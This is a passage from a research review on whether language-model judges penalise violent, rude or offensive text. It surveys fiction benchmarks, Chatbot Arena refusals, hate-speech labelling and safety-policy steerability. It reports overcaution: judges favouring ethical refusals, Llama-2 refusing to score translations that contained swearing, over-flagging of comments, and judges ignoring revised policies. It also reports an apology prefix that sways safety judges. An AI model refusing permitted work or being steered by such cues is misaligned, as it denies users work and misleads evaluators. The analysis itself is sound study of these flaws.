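*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) drew on a larger audience than three teachers by using the votes of Reddit users. It contains 2,480 pairs of stories averaging 550 words, all posted on WritingPrompts since the start of 2023. In each pair, the story with more upvotes is the readers' choice, and a judge is right if it picks the same one.

Upvotes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later, since older stories have had more time to collect votes. In 65% of the remaining pairs, the longer story had more upvotes, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

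Of the ten language models tested as judges without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It agreed with the readers in 73% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 58%. Newer models may do better.

The best judge was thus wrong in 27% of the pairs. A content penalty could have caused some of these errors by leading the judge to choose the tamer story when readers chose the more violent one. Fein and colleagues don't break down the errors by content, so the 27% could include many such cases or none.

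They did study what the readers themselves liked. They turned the difference between the two stories in each pair into a list of numbers and trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to break these lists into 32 features. They then had a language model describe the features in words, and fitted a simple formula to predict from the features which story readers preferred. The formula was right for 61.2% of the pairs not used to fit it. It gave a small negative weight, −0.054, to vivid depictions of pain, illness or death, and a positive weight, 0.139, to dialogue with wit, irony or dark humour. The largest negative weight, −0.288, went to first-person narration that stays focused on the narrator.

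These readers may mark down graphic suffering a little, and a judge that predicts their votes should do the same. But the weight is too small to justify a large deduction, and since no margin of error is given, it may not differ from zero. The feature also combines illness with violence. An earlier version of the paper, *LitBench* by Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), describes a winning story about a woman and her powerful captor, "Decimator", which had dark themes and humour on the edge of obscenity. It was a favourite of both the researchers and the voters, but this is one anecdote from the 50 pairs the researchers read closely.

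A judge could have a severe content penalty and still score well on LitBench, because the feature for vivid pain, illness or death was active in only 4.3% of the pairs. If a judge rejected the more graphic story in every one of these pairs, and readers were about evenly split on them, it would be right in about half. If it agreed with readers 73% of the time elsewhere, its overall accuracy would be 0.043 × 23, or about 1 percentage point, below 73%. Chance alone makes a score of 73% on 2,480 pairs uncertain by about the same amount, so the penalty would hardly affect the judge's ranking on the benchmark.

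The paired format also hides the penalty, because both stories in a pair answer the same prompt. If the prompt calls for a murder, both stories may contain one, in which case the deductions cancel out.

The prompts may also have suppressed any bias against violence. Fein and colleagues wrote six for the judges and used whichever worked best for each family of models. Three asked which story was better written, and three asked which would get more upvotes on Reddit. A learned bias may have less effect when a model is predicting other people's votes. The same model might answer differently if asked Chiang and Lee's question about how enjoyable it finds the story.

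Someone could still test for a penalty by labelling the stories in the published pairs for violence, then checking whether a judge makes more mistakes when readers chose the more violent story than when they chose the tamer one. But 4.3% of 2,480 is only about 107 pairs, enough to detect only a large difference.

### StoryAlign and the stories that GPT-4o did not flag

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) set a harder choice. In each of its 1,133 test items, the judge must pick the preferred story from four written from the same premise. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o did best among the existing models tested, at 66.3%.

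In 509 of the items, a person on WritingPrompts wrote the preferred story and chat models wrote the other three. The researchers assumed the human story was the best, asked annotators to confirm this, and dropped 91 items where the annotators were unsure. In the other 624 items, chat models wrote all four stories.

Xia and colleagues had GPT-4o check all the human-written stories for sensitive content such as violence or explicit material, and it flagged none. They also read ten of the stories and found nothing sensitive. If the stories contain no violence, the benchmark can't be used to test whether models rate violent stories lower.

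That reading is hard to believe, because the stories come from the same forum as the sniper fragment. GPT-4o probably flagged only extreme material and did not count an ordinary murder as sensitive. The researchers' check was too small to settle this. Even if 26% of the stories were sensitive, a random sample of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty.

If the human-written stories contain violence, nobody has marked where it is, so a penalty for it could affect the results unnoticed. This may have happened in Xia and colleagues' study, where existing judges did significantly worse when the preferred story was human-written than when chat models had written all four stories. One scoring method, borrowed from earlier work, picked the preferred story in 94% of the items written entirely by chat models, but in only 54% of those with a human-written winner.

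A content penalty would produce this gap if people write darker stories than chat models do, which is plausible because chat models have learned to keep their writing mild. But Xia and colleagues suggest that language models favour text written by language models, which would produce the gap even if every story were mild. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing the judges' accuracy on peaceful and violent human stories.

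The items written entirely by chat models have a different weakness, because language models helped rank them. Four models first scored the stories, and people ranked the stories from scratch only in the 230 of 624 items where the models disagreed strongly. In the other 394, annotators saw the models' ranking and confirmed or corrected it, leaving it unchanged if they couldn't decide. If all four models marked down violent stories, the "correct" rankings probably include some of that penalty, and a judge with the same penalty would score higher for it.

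### Descriptions of challenged books

The stories in these studies were short and mostly by unknown writers. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked models about published books instead. They chose 200 books that people had formally asked American schools or libraries to restrict, including *Lolita*, *Beloved* and *1984*, and matched them by period and genre with 200 books that had no record of such a request. They put 17 questions about each book to six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Plus and Grok-4.1-Fast. They collected the 40,800 answers in February 2026.

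The models refused to discuss a book in only 30 answers (0.07%), but they were more cautious about the challenged books. Yu and colleagues searched the answers for warnings such as "mature content" and found them in 44.6% of the answers about challenged books and 33.3% of those about the others. The gap ranged from 8.4 percentage points for Claude to 15.3 for Gemini. Hesitant phrases such as "depends on" were about 3 points more common for the challenged books.

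The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their answers about challenged books and 44.5% of their answers about the others. Violence showed the opposite pattern, at 76% for challenged books and 86% for the others. Strong language was also slightly less common for challenged books, at 49% against 55%. Yu and colleagues attribute the result for violence to unchallenged classics such as *War and Peace* and *A Tale of Two Cities*, which contain a lot of it, and to the rarity of Americans challenging a book mainly for its violence. They conclude that the models take the purpose of violence into account and do not treat all of it as a reason for caution.

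This is some evidence against a blanket aversion to violence. If any mention of killing made a model disapprove, the books with more talk of violence should have attracted more warnings, but they attracted fewer. But the evidence is weak because the two groups of books also differ in sexual content, which probably accounts for many of the warnings. A better test would be whether, among the unchallenged books, *War and Peace* gets more warnings than *Pride and Prejudice*.

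A mention of sexual content or violence also isn't a reliable sign that a book contains it. Yu and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the unchallenged books have sexual content, yet it came up in 44.5% of the models' answers about them. Many of these mentions were presumably reassurances that a book has none, and some mentions of violence may have been similar reassurances.

Most importantly, Yu and colleagues measured descriptions, not ratings. A model can report accurately that *War and Peace* contains battles and still give a lower mark to an unknown story with a battle in it. Its training data includes many essays that call Tolstoy's novel a masterpiece, but it can judge a fragment from Reddit only by the text. Yu and colleagues also gave the models only a title and an author, whereas a judge's input includes the violent passage itself.

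The models' caution nevertheless depended on who would read the book. Warnings were 16.8 points more common for challenged books when the user asked whether a high-school teacher should assign the book, 14.5 points when a 13-year-old asked whether to read it, and 5.8 points when the user simply asked whether it was good. If ratings work the same way, a judge told that its readers are adults may deduct less for violence than one that allows for child readers.

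That last question comes closest to asking for a rating. Yu and colleagues labelled the recommendations in the answers as positive, neutral or cautious. These labels could have shown whether the models recommended violent books less positively, but Yu and colleagues report no results for them.

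## Model judges compared with people on refusals and offensive messages

None of the fiction studies marked which stories were violent and then compared how people and models rated them. Research on chatbot refusals and offensive social media posts comes closer to this comparison, because it labels the sensitive items and has both people and models judge them.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two chat models and votes for the better one or for a tie. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the answers from 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. The models' instructions followed a standard format from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which had found that strong model judges can agree with people more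 than 80% of the time.

Pasch used a smaller language model, trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers, to classify the answers into five kinds. An ethical refusal declines a request on grounds of harm, law or morality. A technical refusal declines because the model lacks some ability or information, such as today's news. Ethical and technical disclaimers express a reservation but still answer at least part of the question. The rest are ordinary answers. Ethical refusals made up 2.6% of all answers and technical refusals 3.2%.

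The table gives the percentage of wins, losses and ties for three of the five kinds.

| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

Both judges chose ethical refusals more than three times as often as users did. Pasch calls this moderation bias, a systematic tendency of model judges to reward refusals more than users do. Both judges still preferred the other answer to the ethical refusal in most of the pairs they decided.

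### The effect of ties

The win rates exaggerate the gap between the judges and users because the judges rarely call a tie, which gives every kind of answer more wins and more losses. Ordinary answers and technical refusals also won more often with the judges than with users.

The ratio of wins to losses is a safer measure because it leaves out ties. For ethical refusals, it was 0.16 with users as judges, 0.62 with GPT-4o and 0.46 with Llama. For technical refusals, it was 0.35, 0.45 and 0.37. GPT-4o's ratio was 3.9 times the users' for ethical refusals but only 1.3 times for technical ones. Llama's was 2.9 times the users' for ethical refusals and 1.1 times for technical ones.

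Even this ratio could mislead if the judges decide close cases more or less at random, since random wins help an answer that usually loses. Counting each tie as half a win allows for that. Ethical refusals then score 28.5% with users, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with Llama, while technical refusals score 35.5%, 34% and 28.5% respectively. The gap between judges and users on ethical refusals shrinks to 12 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama, but users still prefer technical refusals, while both judges prefer ethical ones.

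### Technical refusals as a comparison group

Ethical and technical refusals both leave the user without an answer, and both tend to be short. If model judges penalize unhelpful answers less than users do, they should rate both kinds of refusal higher than users do, and by the same amount. If they respond to the ethical reason for refusing, they should rate only ethical refusals higher.

Pasch tested this with regressions that estimated how much each kind of refusal changed an answer's chance of winning, holding constant the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt, and the same properties of the competing answer. Compared with an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 12 when GPT-4o judged and 23 when Llama judged. A technical refusal lowered it by 20, 20 and 29 points, respectively.

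Adjusting for length matters because users reward longer answers more than GPT-4o does. An answer one standard deviation longer than average gained 11 points with users and 6 with GPT-4o. Without the adjustment, GPT-4o could seem to favour refusals when it only penalised short answers less than users did.

Ties affect the regressions too, but in the other direction. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time with users and 50% with Llama, so a refusal could lose more percentage points with Llama. Relative to ordinary answers, technical refusals reduced the win rate by about 56% with users and 59% with Llama, so Llama is probably not much harsher on them than users are. Ethical refusals reduced it by about 89% with users, 46% with Llama and 25% with GPT-4o. The judges' lower rate of ties therefore doesn't explain the difference over ethical refusals.

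The comparison group has a weakness, however, because ethical and technical refusals respond to different prompts and so are judged against different answers. When one model refuses a violent or illegal request, the other may have complied. The judge may then choose the refusal because it rates the other answer's content poorly, which would be closer to a content penalty than to a preference for refusals. Pasch's regressions control for whether the competing answer was itself a refusal, but not for how violent or harmful it was. Having the judge score each answer separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

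Pasch expected moderation bias because developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, which might lead the models to treat a refusal as a sign of good behaviour. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, since Pasch had no versions of the judges without safety training to compare. The wording of refusals may also contribute, because they often include apologies, which can sway a judge on their own.

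### Errors in the labels

The classifier's accuracy was 88%, so some answers in each group are mislabeled. Pasch used the same labels for users and judges, so a wrong label can't by itself make the two disagree. If the classifier confuses ethical and technical refusals, they will look more alike than they are. If 12% of the supposed ethical refusals were really technical ones, the true penalty for an ethical refusal would be about 34 points with users and 10 with GPT-4o, a slightly larger gap than the one Pasch found.

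The 88% is an overall figure for five kinds of answer, though, and accuracy could be lower for ethical refusals, which are rare.

### Whose preferences count

Chatbot Arena's users may not be typical. Some come to test the models, perhaps with deliberately provocative prompts, and may find a refusal more annoying than other people would.

Evidence from ordinary conversations suggests that users dislike refusals, though the effect varies. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs to compare risky prompts that a model refused with very similar ones that the same model answered. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, while the other six showed no clear effect. Writing again isn't always a sign of satisfaction. In one of those six, the estimate suggested that more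 users wrote again after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request.

The way models refuse may explain some of the users' irritation. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons given in 3,200 responses and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds. This shifts the blame onto the user, whereas a technical refusal attributes the problem to the model's limits.

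Pasch deliberately doesn't say whether the users or the judges are right. As with stories, the answer depends on the judge's purpose. A judge's preference for ethical refusals is a bias if the judge is meant to predict Arena votes, but not if it is meant to enforce a safety policy that requires those refusals.

Moderation bias is only indirect evidence of how a judge would rate fiction, because a judge that rates refusals above dangerous answers won't necessarily mark down a crime story.

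### A judge that refused to rate swearing

Model judges sometimes refuse to rate offensive text. Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, asked several models to rate how well Google Translate had preserved the emotion in Chinese social media posts, from 0 (perfect) down to −100. The human scores used for comparison were based on errors marked by two professional translators. Llama-2-13B refused to rate 4.97% of the test posts, fewer than 30 out of about 550, because the originals contained swear words.

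Most of the swear words were interjections and didn't insult anyone. One writer complained about using too much laundry detergent and ended with an expletive. In another refused post, a football fan complained about a biased referee, using a character that literally means "black" but here means underhand. Google translated this as "the referee is so black", and Llama refused to score it because the phrase could seem racist. The original post wasn't racist, and the judge's task was to find translation errors like this one.

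Llama's refusals are a clear case of safety behaviour interfering with an unrelated rating, since the question was about translation, not offensiveness. They aren't evidence that Llama lowered the scores it did give because of offensive content. Qian and colleagues also saw other models refuse, but Yi and DeepSeek, both from Chinese companies, usually gave a score in such cases. The researchers caution that this difference needs testing on more models.

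### What happens when refused items are dropped

Qian and colleagues left out the posts Llama refused to score when they calculated how well its scores matched the human ones. This is a natural choice, but it can change the result of a comparison.

In a hypothetical example, a model judge rates two translation systems on 100 posts, where the best score is 100. It refuses to rate the five posts that contain swearing and rates the rest exactly as people would.

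| System | True mark, 95 posts without swearing | True mark, 5 posts with swearing | True average | Average without refused posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| B | 82 | 20 | 78.9 | 82.0 |

System A is better overall, but B scores two points higher when the evaluator drops the refused posts. Giving every refused post a zero also puts B ahead, by 77.9 to 76.0. Neither method shows that B translates swearing badly, because the judge never rated those translations. The evaluator knows only that A's true average lies between 76 and 81 and B's between 77.9 and 82.9, so they can't tell from the scores which system is better.

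Dropping the refused items can bias the results because refusals usually aren't random. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined cases where models wrongly refused to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. The refused posts were generally more toxic than the average post in the same dataset, according to a separate toxicity classifier, though there were exceptions, such as Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on one dataset.

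Researchers may drop refusals to avoid bias. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models sometimes refused to edit offensive posts, so the researchers used another model to detect the refusals and removed them. This keeps refusals from being counted as edited posts, but it also leaves the sample milder than the original.

Newer models seem to refuse this kind of work much less often. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, with three runs of each, in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*. Only one of the 756,000 responses was unusable. The models were told that the purpose was to identify offensive language, which may have made them less likely to refuse than if they had been asked about translation or enjoyment. Evaluators who ask other questions still need to count missing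 scores.

### Flagging too much and too little

When a judge doesn't refuse to answer, it can still flag messages that people don't find offensive or miss ones that they do. Either error shows how the model interprets sensitive language. But these studies measure judgements of offence directly, so they can't show whether the same language would lower a mark for style or enjoyment.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who had rated social media comments on ten questions. The questions ranged from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The statistical model behind the comparison separates a rater's general strictness from the content of the comment:

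log(p(k) / p(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k).

Here p(k) is the probability that the rater picks answer k, where a higher k means a more hateful comment. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is, and τ(k) is the threshold for moving up to answer k. α is the rater's reluctance to flag. A rater whose α is one unit lower than another's has about 2.7 times the odds of moving up to the next answer.

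Sachdeva and Boudol took θ and δ from the human ratings and estimated α for each model from 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each. All nine models had a lower α than the median human rater, meaning they flagged comments more readily. Half of the human raters are also below the median, so this doesn't make the models extreme.

An extra term in the formula measured whether a model was more or less likely to flag a comment on a particular question than its general tendency predicted. All nine models were more likely than predicted to call a comment hate speech, but they were mostly less likely than predicted to flag comments on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. A simple aversion to violence would not produce this pattern. After reading the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggested that the models apply the general label of hate speech broadly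 but take the severe questions more literally than people do.

How readily the models flagged a comment also varied with its target. In a larger set of 5,990 comments, all nine models flagged hostility towards Muslims more readily than expected, and mostly flagged hostility towards gay people less readily than expected.

More capable models tended to flag less. Across 33 models, α correlated at 0.52 with a general capability index. Results from older or weaker models may therefore overstate how much current models over-flag, although the nine models in the main comparison included some of the strongest available in early 2026.

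Results can vary widely between models. In Reiter and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8% of the same tweets as hate speech. Most of the models' disagreement with people was systematic, since the models were consistent when they repeated a task. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the median agreement between runs was 0.91, compared with 0.54 between models and the majority of human annotators.

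Some of the models' apparent over-flagging may come from how researchers present the task. When asked about offensive language and hate speech together rather than separately, models labelled 2.7 percentage points more tweets as offensive, while people labelled 6.0 points fewer. Researchers who give people one format and models the other could mistake this effect for over-flagging.

In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three games researchers and a model sorted toxic messages from live-streaming chats into eight categories. In 30.6% of the disagreements, the model chose "bullying" where the people chose "profanity", which suggests that it sometimes over-flagged by mistaking a swear word for an attack on someone. However, the sample had only 50 toxic messages, and the people disagreed among themselves at least as much as they disagreed with the model.

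*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) studied TikTok comments about immigration and found that models over-flagged those on border control. Classifiers trained on the models' labels did the same. They wrongly labeled four to five times as many comments on this topic as hate speech as its share of the test set would predict, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. But the topic covered only about 11 test comments and accounted for about 3% of the disagreements between people and models, so removing it hardly changed overall accuracy.

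### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them and use it with pride or affection. A model that reacts mainly to the word itself will treat these uses as hateful.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) or the b-word. Annotators from the communities concerned had labelled the posts, and about 59% of the uses were reclaimed. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where a negative value means less agreement than chance. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, on which almost every system did worse than chance.

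WildGuard, a system from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, along with nearly all the derogatory uses, so it hardly distinguished between them. Its designers built it to check chatbot conversations, so social media posts may be a poor test of it. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation gave many reclaimed uses high scores for hate or harassment, but it also gave many derogatory uses of the b-word a hate score near zero.

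Chance and Chang expected the moderation systems to do worse than the general-purpose models because specialized training might make them less sensitive to context. They found no consistent difference. For example, ShieldGemma did better than the general-purpose Gemma 2, and Llama Guard 3 did about as well as Llama 3. Because general-purpose chat models usually have safety training too, this is weak evidence against the idea that more training on harmful content necessarily makes a model react more crudely to offensive words.

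Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some models and made others worse. When the researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's prompt that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules, the average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The system identified reclaimed uses better partly because it gave lower probabilities overall, which increases the risk of missing real abuse.

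The human standard is also uncertain here. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected these annotations from 21 people and found little agreement even within each community. Agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A different handful of annotators could have produced a different majority for many of the posts.

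The annotators were also told to assume, when labeling a post, that its author belonged to the group in question, whereas WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 received only the post. Without that information, people too might have mistaken some of the affectionate uses for insults.

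## Experiments that change the wording, the tone or the instructions

Existing texts usually differ in several ways at once, as Pasch's ethical and technical refusals did. A researcher can avoid this problem by editing one feature of a text and asking a judge the same question about both versions. If the verdict changes more often than it does when the judge sees the same text twice, the edit caused the extra changes. The researcher can also keep the text and change the instructions to test how closely the judge follows them.

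Neither experiment proves a content penalty, because the change may shift people's ratings as much as the judge's. The experiments also don't show that safety training caused the shift in the judge's ratings.

### Answers in an angry, sad or fearful tone

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the emotional tone of an answer affects a judge. For each of 300 maths problems and 200 school questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote a good answer and a weaker one, then rewrote one of the two in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Six judges picked the better answer before and after the rewrite. The robustness rate is the share of pairs in which a judge made the same choice both times.

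Overall robustness ranged from 65% for Qwen2 to 80% for ChatGPT. These figures understate the effect because they average the pairs in which the weaker answer became emotional with those in which the better answer did. When the weaker answer became emotional, the judges kept their choice in 87% to 99% of the pairs, as expected, since they mostly preferred the other answer already. The table gives the percentage of unchanged choices when the better answer became emotional. The first column of figures is for a repeat without any rewriting.

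| Judge | No rewrite | Cheerful | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 100 | 80 | 66 | 64 | 64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99 | 68 | 27 | 37 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 73 | 34 | 24 | 36 |
| GLM-4 | 97 | 77 | 31 | 38 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 61 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Qwen2 72B | 99 | 73 | 31 | 28 | 24 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that judges tend to prefer answers without emotion, though most of the effect comes from unpleasant emotions. On average, the judges kept their choice 72% of the time after a cheerful rewrite and only 34% to 36% of the time after a sad, angry or fearful one.

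One question was whether the word "laughter" belongs on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both answers correctly said no, but placed "laughter" after "litter", when it comes before "lever". Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed this mistake and chose the more formal answer. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote that answer in an angry tone, ending it with "Get it right!", and Claude switched to the other answer. Claude still called the angry answer more precise, but objected that its confrontational tone might put off some users. ChatGPT had made a similar comment about the sniper story.

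Five students checked the rewrites and found the intended tone in at least 98% of the rewritten better answers, and no unintended bias in 93% to 97%. Flawed rewrites are too rare to explain why about two-thirds of the choices changed.

However, Ye and colleagues didn't measure which answers people preferred. A student who wants help with fractions would probably also choose a calm explanation over an angry one. The judges' criteria included helpfulness, which tone can reasonably affect. The experiment therefore shows that the judges reacted strongly to unpleasant tone, but not how much of that reaction was bias.

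ChatGPT's higher robustness doesn't necessarily mean that it tolerates anger better, because a judge that often picks whichever answer comes first will keep its choice whatever the tone. In a separate test with other questions, ChatGPT chose the same answer in only 57% of pairs when the two answers were swapped, compared with 76% to 83% for the other judges.

These results may not carry over to fiction, where the angry speaker is usually a character and not the assistant.

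### Sarcasm, factual errors and the weight of safety

*Style Outweighs Substance* reports an even stronger reaction to rudeness. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote one model's answers to 500 benchmark questions in an obnoxious tone, with instructions not to write anything offensive or harmful. It also judged the answers, comparing each with one from an older GPT-4 model. The sarcastic tone cut the rewritten model's score by 96%, while changing one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%.

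A score of 50 would fall to 2 for sarcasm and to about 44 for factual errors. The sarcastic answers were rude without being dangerous, which makes this result relevant to Chiang and Lee's remark about "impolite" stories. But compressing the answers as much as possible also cut the score by 63%. Since brevity has nothing to do with safety, a large penalty alone doesn't show that safety training caused it.

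The same work contains evidence against the idea that judges apply a hidden safety criterion. *Style Outweighs Substance* uses the term "implicit reweighting" for cases where a judge asked for an overall verdict on several criteria gives some much more weight than others without being told to. As described earlier, the overall scores followed style almost perfectly, while most models had nearly the same safety score. The pattern for style held for all four judges. On average, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

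A correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores, so the figure for safety may look high even if the models' safety scores barely differ. If three models score 50.1, 50.2 and 50.3 for safety and 20, 40 and 60 overall, the correlation is perfect, but differences of 0.1 points in safety can't plausibly explain differences of 20 points overall.

This is strong evidence against the idea that judges implicitly score every text for safety, but weaker evidence against other forms of spillover. The benchmark questions were largely technical, so the answers had little opportunity to differ in safety. A judge could also penalise rudeness in its style score, so a preference for polite text learned in training might never appear in a score labelled "safety". *Style Outweighs Substance* describes the answers of the model that did well on the benchmark as wordy, didactic and blandly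 polite.

### An apology in front of an unsafe answer

A polite phrase can also make an unsafe answer look safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed this with 11 judges and 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse. They added the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." to the beginning of models' answers to these prompts and left the rest unchanged. One altered answer, for example, apologised and then supplied the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real.

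In the first test, each judge saw an answer with and without the apology and decided which was safer or whether they were equally safe. The correct verdict was always a tie. The net preference is the percentage of wins for the apologetic version minus the percentage for the original, so 100 means the apologetic version always won.

The second, more realistic test paired answers from two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured how much a model's win rate rose when they added the apology to all its answers. They ran both tests with the answers in both orders, so that a bias toward the first or second answer would largely cancel out.

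| Judge | Net preference for the apology, same answer (%) | Change in a model's win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R+ | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The apology decided GPT-4 Turbo's choice almost every time (97%), but this does not show that it had a large effect on perceived safety, because even a slight preference settles every comparison between otherwise identical answers. The 15-point change in the second test is a better guide to the practical effect, and it is still enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

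Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant expected the effect because models often apologise when they refuse unsafe requests, so an apology is a cue for safety. This resembles the idea that sensitive words act as cues, except that here the cue raises the rating. However, the added sentence also presents the response as a refusal, and the judges may have reacted to that.

Not every phrase that often accompanies a refusal had a large effect on the judges' preferences. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ended the answers with an offer to help with something else, the net preference in the first test changed by at most 17 points, toward the answers with the offer for some judges and away from them for others.

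The two exceptions to the common preference for apologies both come from Cohere, the company where Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant worked. Command R+ almost always correctly judged the two versions a tie, but the smaller Command R strongly preferred the one without the apology. Models that agreed more with human labels were not reliably more resistant to such phrases.

All of these judges were asked about safety, and the experiment has no quality scores. It therefore can't show whether a judge that takes an apology as a sign of safety also rates the answer as better written.

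### Changing the safety policy

A judge that overreacts to a word or a tone might still do better once its instructions explain what counts as unsafe. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were trained specifically to classify unsafe text.

The judges labelled user requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Alloula and colleagues then changed the policy and counted how many verdicts changed. They call this share the judge's steerability:

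Steerability = (1/N) Σ 1{f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)}.

Here f(xᵢ | s) is the judge's verdict on request xᵢ under the original policy s, and s′ is the new policy. The expression in braces counts as 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they don't. N is the number of requests.

The original policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. It allowed neutral information on all of these subjects except child sexual abuse. Policy A, the first new policy, made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Policy B made any mention of the five subjects unsafe, so even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" should count as unsafe.

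Human annotators had recorded the subject and severity of each request, so Alloula and colleagues could work out the correct verdict under any policy. Their main dataset contained 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. On average, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%.

Removing the policy also changed the judges' accuracy on the original task by no more than 0.02. They had apparently learned a boundary between safe and unsafe content in training that was similar to the policy's, so agreement with human labels on an ordinary test can't show whether a judge uses the policy.

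Alloula and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results. Weng, Feng and Xie tested four judges and found that some could adapt when the definition of safety changed from strict to lenient. Murugadoss and colleagues found that the best judges did better without detailed instructions.

### Categories 1 and 2

To test whether the judges had failed because the new policies were hard to understand, Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same requests into "Category 1" and "Category 2". The rules for these categories matched those for unsafe and safe. Steerability more than doubled, although it still fell short of what the policies required.

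Steerability counts wrong changes as well as right ones, so the table below gives accuracy. In each cell, the first number is for the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and the second is for the labels 1 and 2. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Texts | Original policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 67.2 / 68.1 | 57.5 / 68.1 | 54.1 / 55.9 |
| Multilingual requests with answers | 72.6 / 70.8 | 68.9 / 69.3 | 68.4 / 49.4 |
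| English requests with new slang or events | 66.4 / 67.5 | 62.5 / 64.3 | 63.4 / 62.9 |
| The same English requests with answers | 65.7 / 63.8 | 66.8 / 69.0 | 62.1 / 69.4 |
| Sorry-Bench requests with answers | 78.2 / 78.1 | 80.2 / 82.7 | 73.2 / 76.9 |

The clearest result is for policy A on the multilingual requests. Accuracy fell from 67.2% to 57.5% with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" but didn't fall with neutral labels, so the judges could evidently apply the rule. Across the two new policies, neutral labels raised accuracy in eight of ten comparisons, though some gains were tiny. In one case, accuracy dropped from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing, so the extra changes must often have been wrong.

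The relabelled task changed the prompt's layout as well as its labels. The original prompt described high- and low-severity content and said that high-severity content was unsafe. The new one listed, for each subject, what belonged in Category 1 and in Category 2. This layout may have made an unusual rule easier for some judges to apply. It made little difference under the original policy, but that policy matched what the judges had already learned.

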